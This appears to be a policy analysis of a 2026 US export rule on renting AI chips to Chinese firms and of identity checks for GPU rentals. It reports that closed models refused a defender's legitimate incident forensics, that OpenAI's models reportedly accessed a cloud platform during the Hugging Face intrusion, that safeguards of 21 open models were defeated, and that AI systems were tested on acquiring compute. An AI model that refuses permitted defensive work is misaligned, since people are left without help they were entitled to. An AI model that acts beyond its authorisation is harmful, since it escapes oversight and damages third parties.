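Under the per-customer reading, a Chinese start-up that rents one H200 node uses about 1% of its limit. It would have to rent 94 more before anyone needed a licence.

If all covered customers count together, the start-up's node uses 1% of a limit that it shares with every other covered company at the data centre. If the data centre already rents 94 nodes to covered companies, adding the start-up's node would exceed the limit. The data centre, not the start-up, would need the licence, but it might turn the start-up away to avoid applying. A renter that isn't a covered company, and isn't working for one, adds nothing to the count under either reading.

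There are sensible arguments both for counting each customer separately and for adding customers together. BIS is mainly worried about companies that train advanced models, and a company can't train one on nodes that its competitors are renting, which favours counting separately. But a data centre could then rent 90 H200 nodes to each of 20 Chinese companies without a licence. Those 1,800 nodes would have 228 million TPP, 19 times the threshold, and BIS is unlikely to have intended that. Until BIS clarifies the point, a cautious operator would add up the TPP it rents to all its covered customers.

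Many hosts are too small to reach the threshold. A data centre with fewer than 95 H200 nodes stays below it even if it rents every node to a Chinese company, unless it counts as linked to others. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that data centres are linked if they are connected, physically or digitally, so that they can operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data.

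Independent hosts on Vast.ai probably aren't linked in this sense because, although they advertise on the same website, a customer's work doesn't move between their machines. RunPod's data centres are a harder case because they share stored data through its global volumes. That may not be enough to link them, since the definition also involves balancing work between sites, but RunPod would have more reason than Vast.ai to get legal advice. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider keeping the computing power for covered customers separate from the rest.

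### What suppliers and data centres have to find out

A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of how the data centre will use the hardware. Jones Day points out that, under the export rules, knowledge includes being aware that a particular use is highly probable. A manufacturer can't protect itself by not asking, because BIS expects it, in a note to § 744.24, to obtain information about the data centre's customer checks. Those checks must establish whether anyone in China or another listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS wants to prevent companies from avoiding the rule by reorganising or spinning off a subsidiary.

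A data centre that can't or won't provide enough information is a red flag under the note. Unless the supplier resolves the problem before the sale, it is presumed to know that the data centre will exceed the threshold. Suppliers must also warn buyers that a later change of use could require a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Suppose a host in Warsaw wants ten H200 nodes to rent out through Vast.ai. The manufacturer asks who the host's customers are, but the host doesn't know because Vast.ai holds the accounts. That is a red flag under the wording of the note. The manufacturer could probably resolve it by pointing out that ten nodes have only 1.3 million TPP, so the host couldn't cross the threshold whoever its customers were. A data centre with thousands of nodes couldn't use this argument and would need information about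 its customers.

An ordinary identity check doesn't provide the information needed to identify covered customers. A passport shows who a person is, but it doesn't reveal that their employer has a parent company in Shenzhen, and an email address and payment record don't reliably reveal this either. A provider could ask business customers where their headquarters and ultimate parent are, and check the answers against company registers. If all covered customers count towards one limit, a large provider would have reason to ask even customers who rent a single node.

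Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes further difficulties for IaaS providers. Several customers may share the same hardware, work may move between connected sites, and an intermediary may hide who is using the computing power. Renting a whole node to one customer avoids the first two problems but not the third.

### Services that already existed

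Some foreign data centres were already providing "significant" computing power to covered companies when BIS published the rule. To continue, they must obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and notes that a data centre must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. Meeting the deadline therefore depends partly on how quickly BIS processes applications.

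The rule doesn't define "significant" for this purpose, though WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million threshold. If so, a data centre that rents only a few nodes to Chinese companies doesn't need to apply.

Such a data centre may still have to consider the October 2023 control on chips "for an entity" in China. BIS now maintains that this control always required a supplier to have a licence if a covered company was the data centre's main remote user, with more than 50% of its total computing power. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

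Holland & Knight's description of the older control mentions no minimum amount of computing power, so the control could in theory affect a very small host. If a Chinese company rented the Warsaw host's only node most of the time, that company would be the main user. It is unclear whether BIS would call a single server a data centre, or whether the control would apply to a host that bought the server to rent to anyone. BIS has little reason to pursue such a case, but the host can't rely on the 12 million threshold, which belongs to the new control.

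### What the rule leaves out

**Nodes in the United States.** Although BIS's introduction refers to data centres "wherever located", § 744.24 applies only when someone exports or re-exports a chip, or transfers it within a foreign country. Moving a chip from a US warehouse to a US data centre is none of these. National Law Review therefore concludes that the text doesn't cover computing power rented from a facility in the United States. A Chinese company could rent 95 nodes in Texas without triggering the new control. The identification rule proposed in 2024 would require the American provider to check who the company was, but it isn't in force.

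The node's location matters, not the rental company's. WilmerHale notes that the rule has no exception for foreign data centres that American companies operate. A node that RunPod rents to a covered company therefore counts towards the threshold if it is in Europe, but not if it is in Texas.

**Customers from other countries** are outside the rule unless they have a parent in a listed country or are working for a covered company. A Portuguese company without such ties can rent any number of nodes, although a provider may ask about its owners first. A Chinese company's Lisbon subsidiary is covered because its ultimate parent's headquarters counts as well as its own.

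Jones Day describes the covered group more broadly, including businesses that individuals in a listed country own or control. That would include a Portuguese company whose sole owner lives in Shanghai. BIS's summary of the licence requirement mentions only where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Jones Day's wording resembles the note on customer checks, so individual ownership may be something a data centre has to ask about but not enough to make the customer a covered company. However, Holland & Knight reads the note as widening the meaning of "parent" to include control.

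**Individuals** renting for themselves also seem to be outside the new control. BIS's summary refers to "companies", and its introduction refers to an "entity" with a headquarters or an ultimate parent company, neither of which a person has. A student in Beijing who rented a node in Frankfurt for her own project would apparently not be covered, unless she rented it for an employer that was a covered company. Nationality makes no difference, so a Chinese citizen working for a university in Lisbon isn't covered either. Sanctions law may still rule out a customer in Iran or Cuba.

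Together, these gaps exclude most people who rent a single node to run an open model. The rule also does not help identify someone who misuses a model unless that person is renting for a covered company, and even then the provider may record only who owns the company, not the user's name.

### Whether BIS has the authority

The Export Control Reform Act lets the government control exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale doubts that this authority covers everything in the November rule. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity wasn't subject to the export regulations, and it had supported a bill to give it power over remote access. BIS went ahead with the rule even though Congress hasn't passed that bill.

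BIS can answer that the rule still regulates hardware, because the licence requirement applies to sending chips to a data centre, and export rules have long restricted hardware according to how the recipient will use it. BIS also calls the rule a logical extension of its existing controls, since covered companies already needed a licence to obtain the chips themselves. Supporting a bill doesn't prove that BIS lacked the power, because an agency may want Congress to confirm an authority it believes it already has, so that nobody can challenge it in court.

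This answer is most convincing for new shipments. If a manufacturer sells servers to a data centre in Frankfurt, an export clearly takes place, and the government can attach conditions to it. The answer is less convincing when a data centre already has the servers and accepts a new customer. BIS has to call that a transfer, although the servers stay with the same company in the same building. The 90-day requirement is even more doubtful because, as WilmerHale observes, BIS doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would lift.

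BIS's claim that the 2023 control "has never been limited" to chips sent to covered companies as recipients or end users is also open to dispute. The claim has some support, because BIS (2026) had already reminded exporters in guidance of 31 May 2026 that chips "for" such companies needed a licence. But BIS also told genuine data-centre operators in that guidance that they didn't have to stop existing activities if they otherwise followed the rules. Companies that relied on BIS's earlier advice about computing capacity could reasonably have thought renting was legal. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier arrangements "contestable" and suggests that affected companies consider raising their concerns during the comment period.

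If Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act, BIS would have a much firmer basis for controlling rentals from then on, but the Act wouldn't necessarily settle whether companies had been breaking the law since 2023.

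## The case for and against identity checks on small rentals

The November export rule does not cover most people who rent a single node, and the US identification rule is still a proposal. Whether governments should go further depends on how much harm someone could do with an open model on one node, and on whether a customer record would help prevent or solve a resulting crime.

### What the models can do, and who would notice

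In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on hacking tasks. It found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, each fit on eight H200s.

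AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, in areas such as finding vulnerabilities and reverse engineering. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. In a longer test, the models tried to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. V4 Pro didn't get as far as the weaker Sonnet 4.5, released seven months before it, so it is further behind on long attacks than the overall range suggests. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so a well-protected company would be harder to break into.

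Moonshot's Kimi K3, which fits on one node of eight B300s, has since overtaken GLM-5.2. The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found K3 to be the best open model on offensive cyber tasks but still far behind the leading US models. K3 helped with exploit development and offensive operations without refusing.

Stronger refusals might not help much, because people can change a model once they have its weights. Researchers from Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and defeated the safeguards of every one, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026).

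Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, scams and attempts at biological misuse. DeepSeek couldn't produce a similar report about people who run its models on rented servers, because neither DeepSeek nor the rental company normally sees their prompts.

### Evidence of misuse

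There seems to be no publicly documented crime committed with a full-size open model on rented GPUs. The closest known cases are cyberattacks in which attackers used other people's computers or accounts.

Checking new customers' identities would not have stopped two reported attacks, because the cloud accounts belonged to the victims. Google suspects that UNC6508, an espionage group linked to China, installed an open-weight model on cloud computers it had already broken into, according to Ticong's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (2026). The group got free computing power and kept its prompts away from the AI companies that might have noticed them. In April 2026, another attacker found an exposed GitHub access token and used it to start powerful GPU servers at the victim's expense, according to SiliconANGLE. SecurityBrief US describes what seems to be the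 same intrusion and adds that the attacker tried to get a higher GPU quota.

Other attackers use models that somebody else is already running. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) explains that this makes the owner pay for the computing and lets the attackers stay anonymous. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and an attack program sent it a full set of instructions for planning break-ins. The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests, though most only probed for AI services, tried stolen keys or looked for exposed configuration files.

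Criminals also seem to prefer commercial chatbots to running their own models. Using a commercial service takes less money and skill than setting up a node. Transmit Security reports that the security company CrowdStrike found 550% more mentions of ChatGPT than of any other model on criminal forums. Forum posts are a rough guide, since people talk more about famous products. But Google also found that Xanthorox, a service advertised to criminals as an independent model, ran on jailbroken commercial models.

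The lack of documented cases doesn't prove that misuse of rented nodes is rare. Victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all. Investigators may also have had few chances to notice one, because open models only recently became this good at hacking.

### The study of exposed servers

Over 293 days, the cybersecurity companies SentinelOne and Censys scanned the internet for servers running Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own hardware. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that they found 175,108 servers that strangers could reach, in 130 countries.

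The researchers could read the system prompts (standing instructions that tell a model how to behave) of roughly a quarter of the models they observed. They judged 7.5% of those prompts could enable harm, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. That is about 2% of all models observed, but the researchers couldn't tell how many of the models whose prompts they couldn't read had similar instructions. The prompts also aren't proof that anyone committed a crime.

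These findings are weak evidence about rented eight-GPU nodes because most of the servers ran much smaller models. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the weight formats the researchers recorded were 4-bit. At four bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up about 4 to 7 GB, around 1% of what DeepSeek-V3 needs, and can run on a gaming PC. About a third of the servers were on home or telecom networks.

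The scan could find only Ollama servers that were open to the internet. Someone who runs DeepSeek-R1 with vLLM and connects through SSH wouldn't appear in the results, whatever they were using it for. The study does show that criminals can find free computing power instead of renting it. According to Carrier Management (2026), the researchers warned that hackers could take over exposed servers to produce spam, phishing messages or disinformation.

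### Is renting the cheapest way to run a full-size model?

Supporters of identity checks can argue that rental companies are a good place to apply them because few people can afford to buy a node. Renting one for a four-hour session with DeepSeek-R1 costs about $184, while buying an H200 node costs $300,000 or more. A check at the rental company would therefore affect many people who could not realistically run the full model on their own hardware.

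But people can use a full-size model without running it themselves. AISI estimated that an attempt at its simulated network attack, using up to 100 million tokens, would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro at the prices the models' developers charge for hosted access. At RunPod's November price, $1.19 would rent eight H200s for less than two minutes. Processing 100 million tokens at DeepSeek-R1's full-load rate would take a node about three and a half hours and cost $150. An agent would probably need less time because it resends much of the same text, but hosted access would still be much cheaper.

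Renting is the cheapest way to run a full-size model only for customers who want control of the server. Some want that control to protect medical records or study a model's internal workings, but others may want it to hide a crime, and the order doesn't show the rental company which reason a customer has.

### Would a record help investigators?

Suppose the police trace a cyberattack on a hospital to a rented server in a Dallas data centre. If the rental company had checked the customer's passport, the police could have a name within days, without having to follow email and payment records through several companies.

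This works only if the evidence leads to the node, as it might if an AI agent attacks the hospital directly from there. But if the renter uses the model to write a fraudulent email and sends it from somewhere else, the victim has no reason to suspect that a rented node was involved. Identity checks would therefore help more with automated attacks than with fraud or dangerous advice.

Checks might also deter people who would otherwise try something illegal on impulse. Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, reports that some attackers register their own cloud accounts for attacks instead of relying on stolen ones. With checks in place, those attackers would have to use a real identity, find a false one or go elsewhere. This doesn't show how often a check would change what they do.

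Researchers have also tested whether AI systems can obtain computing power for themselves. Egan and Heim suggest checking that a legitimate legal entity is behind each account.

### Does the comparison with banks hold?

One argument for identity checks on rentals of powerful computers is that banks have to identify even customers who open an account with a few dollars, and most people accept showing a bank their ID. But a name is less useful to a GPU provider, which can't compare it with the customer's transactions as a bank can.

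The history of bank checks also gives some reason for doubt. Egan and Heim describe how American regulators failed to enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. A rule for GPU providers might have the same problem, especially if it covered hundreds of small companies and marketplace hosts.

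Enforcement also costs money. The 2024 federal budget allocated $229 million to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the US agency that enforces these duties. Financial institutions in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance in 2022. Most of that paid for work a GPU provider wouldn't do, such as monitoring transactions, so cloud companies' costs can't be forecast from it. But it shows that a simple duty to know one's customers can become expensive as regulators add to it.

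### Would offenders go elsewhere?

Someone who wants to avoid an American identity check could rent from a foreign provider. Egan and Heim acknowledge that if the United States acted alone, customers who care most about privacy might move to countries with looser rules. Honest customers might move as well, and American companies would then lose business without making anyone safer.

Governments have dealt with a similar problem in banking by agreeing on common standards. The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989, and it publishes lists of countries with inadequate safeguards so that banks can be more cautious with customers from those countries. The United States could use its control over chip exports to pressure foreign data centres. But the banking standards took decades to develop, and many of the servers that criminals could use are already abroad.

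Few individuals would buy a node to avoid a check, although a government or a large criminal group could. Running a compressed version of a model on fewer GPUs is a more realistic way to avoid one. NVIDIA's 4-bit version of R1 runs on four B200s, and other versions need less memory. A commenter on Hugging Face's disclosure of the July intrusion claimed that GLM-5.2 runs on four of NVIDIA's small "Spark" computers, which is plausible only for a heavily compressed version. But a hacker may not care whether the weights are in the original format. A check that applied only to eight-GPU rentals would therefore miss some models that are nearly as useful for crime.

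Some alternatives might be better for investigators. If an identity check led someone to use a model-hosting company instead of renting a server, that company would process the prompts and could look for abuse. It might see a crime in progress, which the rental company normally can't.

The worst outcome of requiring identity checks would be more criminals hijacking other people's servers, which would leave the police with a record of the victim instead of the attacker. Criminals already hijack servers even though rentals don't require checks, mainly because hijacking is free, and requiring checks might give them another reason.

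### Stolen identities and innocent customers

A verified account can still mislead investigators. Criminals buy stolen developer credentials on underground markets and use them to take over companies' cloud accounts, according to CTech's summary of Google's findings. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) tracks discussion of getting around KYC on criminal forums as a separate category.

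In the July intrusion at Hugging Face, the customer record pointed to the wrong party. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models used a customer's account at Modal, a cloud platform, during the attack. Modal's chief technology officer said the customer had left a service open that let anyone on the internet run code, according to Information Age's *OpenAI rogue AI claims another victim*. A passport check would have given Modal more information about a customer that had nothing to do with the attack. The customer's name could still have been useful, because that company might have had logs of the connections to its service. OpenAI says its own security team discovered the activity, so the developer's monitoring was more useful here than an identity check at Modal could have been.

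Identity checks can be useful even though some people will get past them by fraud. Obtaining a stolen identity takes time or money and creates more chances to make a mistake, so a check may stop careless offenders even if it fails against professional ones. However, people who commit more serious crimes are more likely to have the skill or money to avoid the check, so it could prevent less harm than the number of people it stops would suggest.

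### What checks cost honest users

The Commerce Department estimated that verifying one foreign customer would take an employee 20 minutes, and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition put the cost of that time at $39. That is about a fifth of the cost of a four-hour session with R1, but 0.1% of the cost of a month's rental. If a student bought $5 of credit on Vast.ai, the check would cost nearly eight times as much. Automated checks could be cheaper, and a customer might need only one per provider, but the burden would still be greatest for people who rent very little.

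A simple calculation shows how much harm a check would have to prevent to cover its cost:

harm per misuse case = cost per check ÷ (share of customers who misuse a node × share of cases prevented)

Suppose one customer in 100,000 would commit a serious crime and the checks would prevent one such crime in ten. At $39 per check, the average crime would have to cause $39 million of harm for the checks to break even. If one customer in 1,000 would commit such a crime, $390,000 would be enough. These rates are made up, and there seem to be no good estimates of the real ones. The calculation also leaves out the value of catching someone after a crime, the loss of privacy, and the harm of turning away honest customers.

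Some customers would lose more than 20 minutes to an identity check. A refugee may have no valid passport, and a researcher in a country with few digital records may fail an automated check. Providers or their contractors would hold more copies of identity documents, which thieves could steal. AISI notes that some safety research, including work by its own staff, requires access to a model's weights. A university could verify a shared account once, but an independent researcher would have to complete the check alone.

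### Hugging Face's defence

Hugging Face's response to the July intrusion is the best-known example of an open model helping a defender. Its staff wanted to use AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. They first tried leading closed models, but the providers' safety systems blocked requests that contained real attack commands, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused much of the work.

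The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure. The agents took hours, instead of the usual days, to work out the timeline and which passwords and keys the attacker had reached. The attacker's data and Hugging Face's stolen credentials also stayed inside the company.

Hugging Face used a 4-bit version of GLM-5.2 made by NVIDIA, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The case shows the value of running an open model on a private server, but not that a defender needs the full-size model or has to rent a node from a stranger. A smaller company without suitable GPUs might well have to rent them, and an identity check could delay it at a bad time, perhaps by a day or two if staff had to review its documents.

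A company could avoid this delay by verifying its account in advance. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model before an incident, and they could set up a rental account at the same time. People who hadn't expected to need an account would still have to wait, unless the provider let them start work while it checked their documents.

The intrusion also started a wider argument about open models. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that NVIDIA founded an alliance to give defenders open models they can control. The alliance's members and other companies signed a letter urging American policymakers not to restrict such models too early. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he had never called for a ban, but that open models might help attackers more than defenders in some areas.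 He wants developers to settle the question by testing each model before its release.

Identity checks could appeal to people on both sides of this dispute because they would leave the models available to everyone. But they wouldn't undo the release of a dangerous model, and if such a model helped someone cause a catastrophe, a record of who rented the node would be of little use afterwards.

### Comparing four designs

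Governments could ask providers to check everyone's documents, check only larger customers, keep better records, or respond to reports of abuse. The table shows how each option would apply to someone who rents eight H200s for four hours.

| Design | Does it reach a four-hour rental? | Cost to honest users | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks for everyone | Yes, before it starts | Time, privacy and perhaps a fee, even for tiny rentals | Stolen identities and hijacked accounts |
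| Checks above a number of GPU-hours | Only if the threshold is about 32 GPU-hours or less | None below the threshold | GPU-hours don't show which model someone can run |
| Record-keeping without documents | Yes | Some loss of privacy, little extra time | Names may be false |
| Abuse reporting | Usually only after it ends | Almost none, except for mistaken suspensions | Someone has to notice the abuse |

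Checking every customer's identity documents would give investigators the most information about a four-hour rental. It would also cover people who rent one cheap GPU to edit a video, unless the rule exempted them. Providers would have to handle far more checks, most of them on customers whose rentals couldn't run a full-size model.

A GPU-hour threshold could spare those customers, but like a threshold for total operations, it treats four hours on eight GPUs the same as 32 hours on one. A threshold of 1,000 GPU-hours would exempt someone who used an eight-GPU node for three working weeks. A rule could instead apply to any rental with more than 1,000 GB of GPU memory in one machine. That would cover eight H200s from the first minute and exempt people who rent a single GPU. However, many compressed models could run on machines below the threshold, and the government would have to revise it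 as chips and models changed.

A record-keeping rule would require less of customers than identity checks. The provider would keep the account details, payment reference and IP addresses, and a log of which account used which machine and when. RunPod already collects most of this information, so a rule would mainly set a minimum standard and a retention period. Record-keeping would work less well for cryptocurrency than for card payments, unless the payment company had verified the payer.

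On a marketplace, the platform, not the host, would have to keep the records. Longer records could also harm honest users, because they would reveal when people worked, where they connected from and how much computing they bought. A thief or an overreaching government could misuse that information.

Abuse reporting would start with evidence that something had gone wrong. If a hospital complained about an attack from a rented server, the provider would have to preserve the records, investigate and suspend the account if necessary. This could stop an attack lasting several days, like the one on Hugging Face, but a four-hour rental would normally end before anyone complained. The provider would then need good records to identify the customer. It would also have to let customers respond, since someone whose server had been hijacked could otherwise lose access while trying to fix it.

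Providers could share abuse reports so that a customer suspended by one company couldn't immediately rent from another. Egan and Heim point out that American competition law may restrict how competitors share information, though the authorities have said that properly designed sharing about cyber threats is unlikely to cause problems. Sharing could also lead several providers to turn away an innocent customer because of one mistaken report, so people would need a way to correct errors.

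A rule could also combine these designs. Egan and Heim proposed "light touch" checks for all cloud customers and full investigations only for those training frontier models. Someone renting one node for an afternoon would get the lighter check, and the burden would depend on whether that meant keeping a payment record or asking for a passport.
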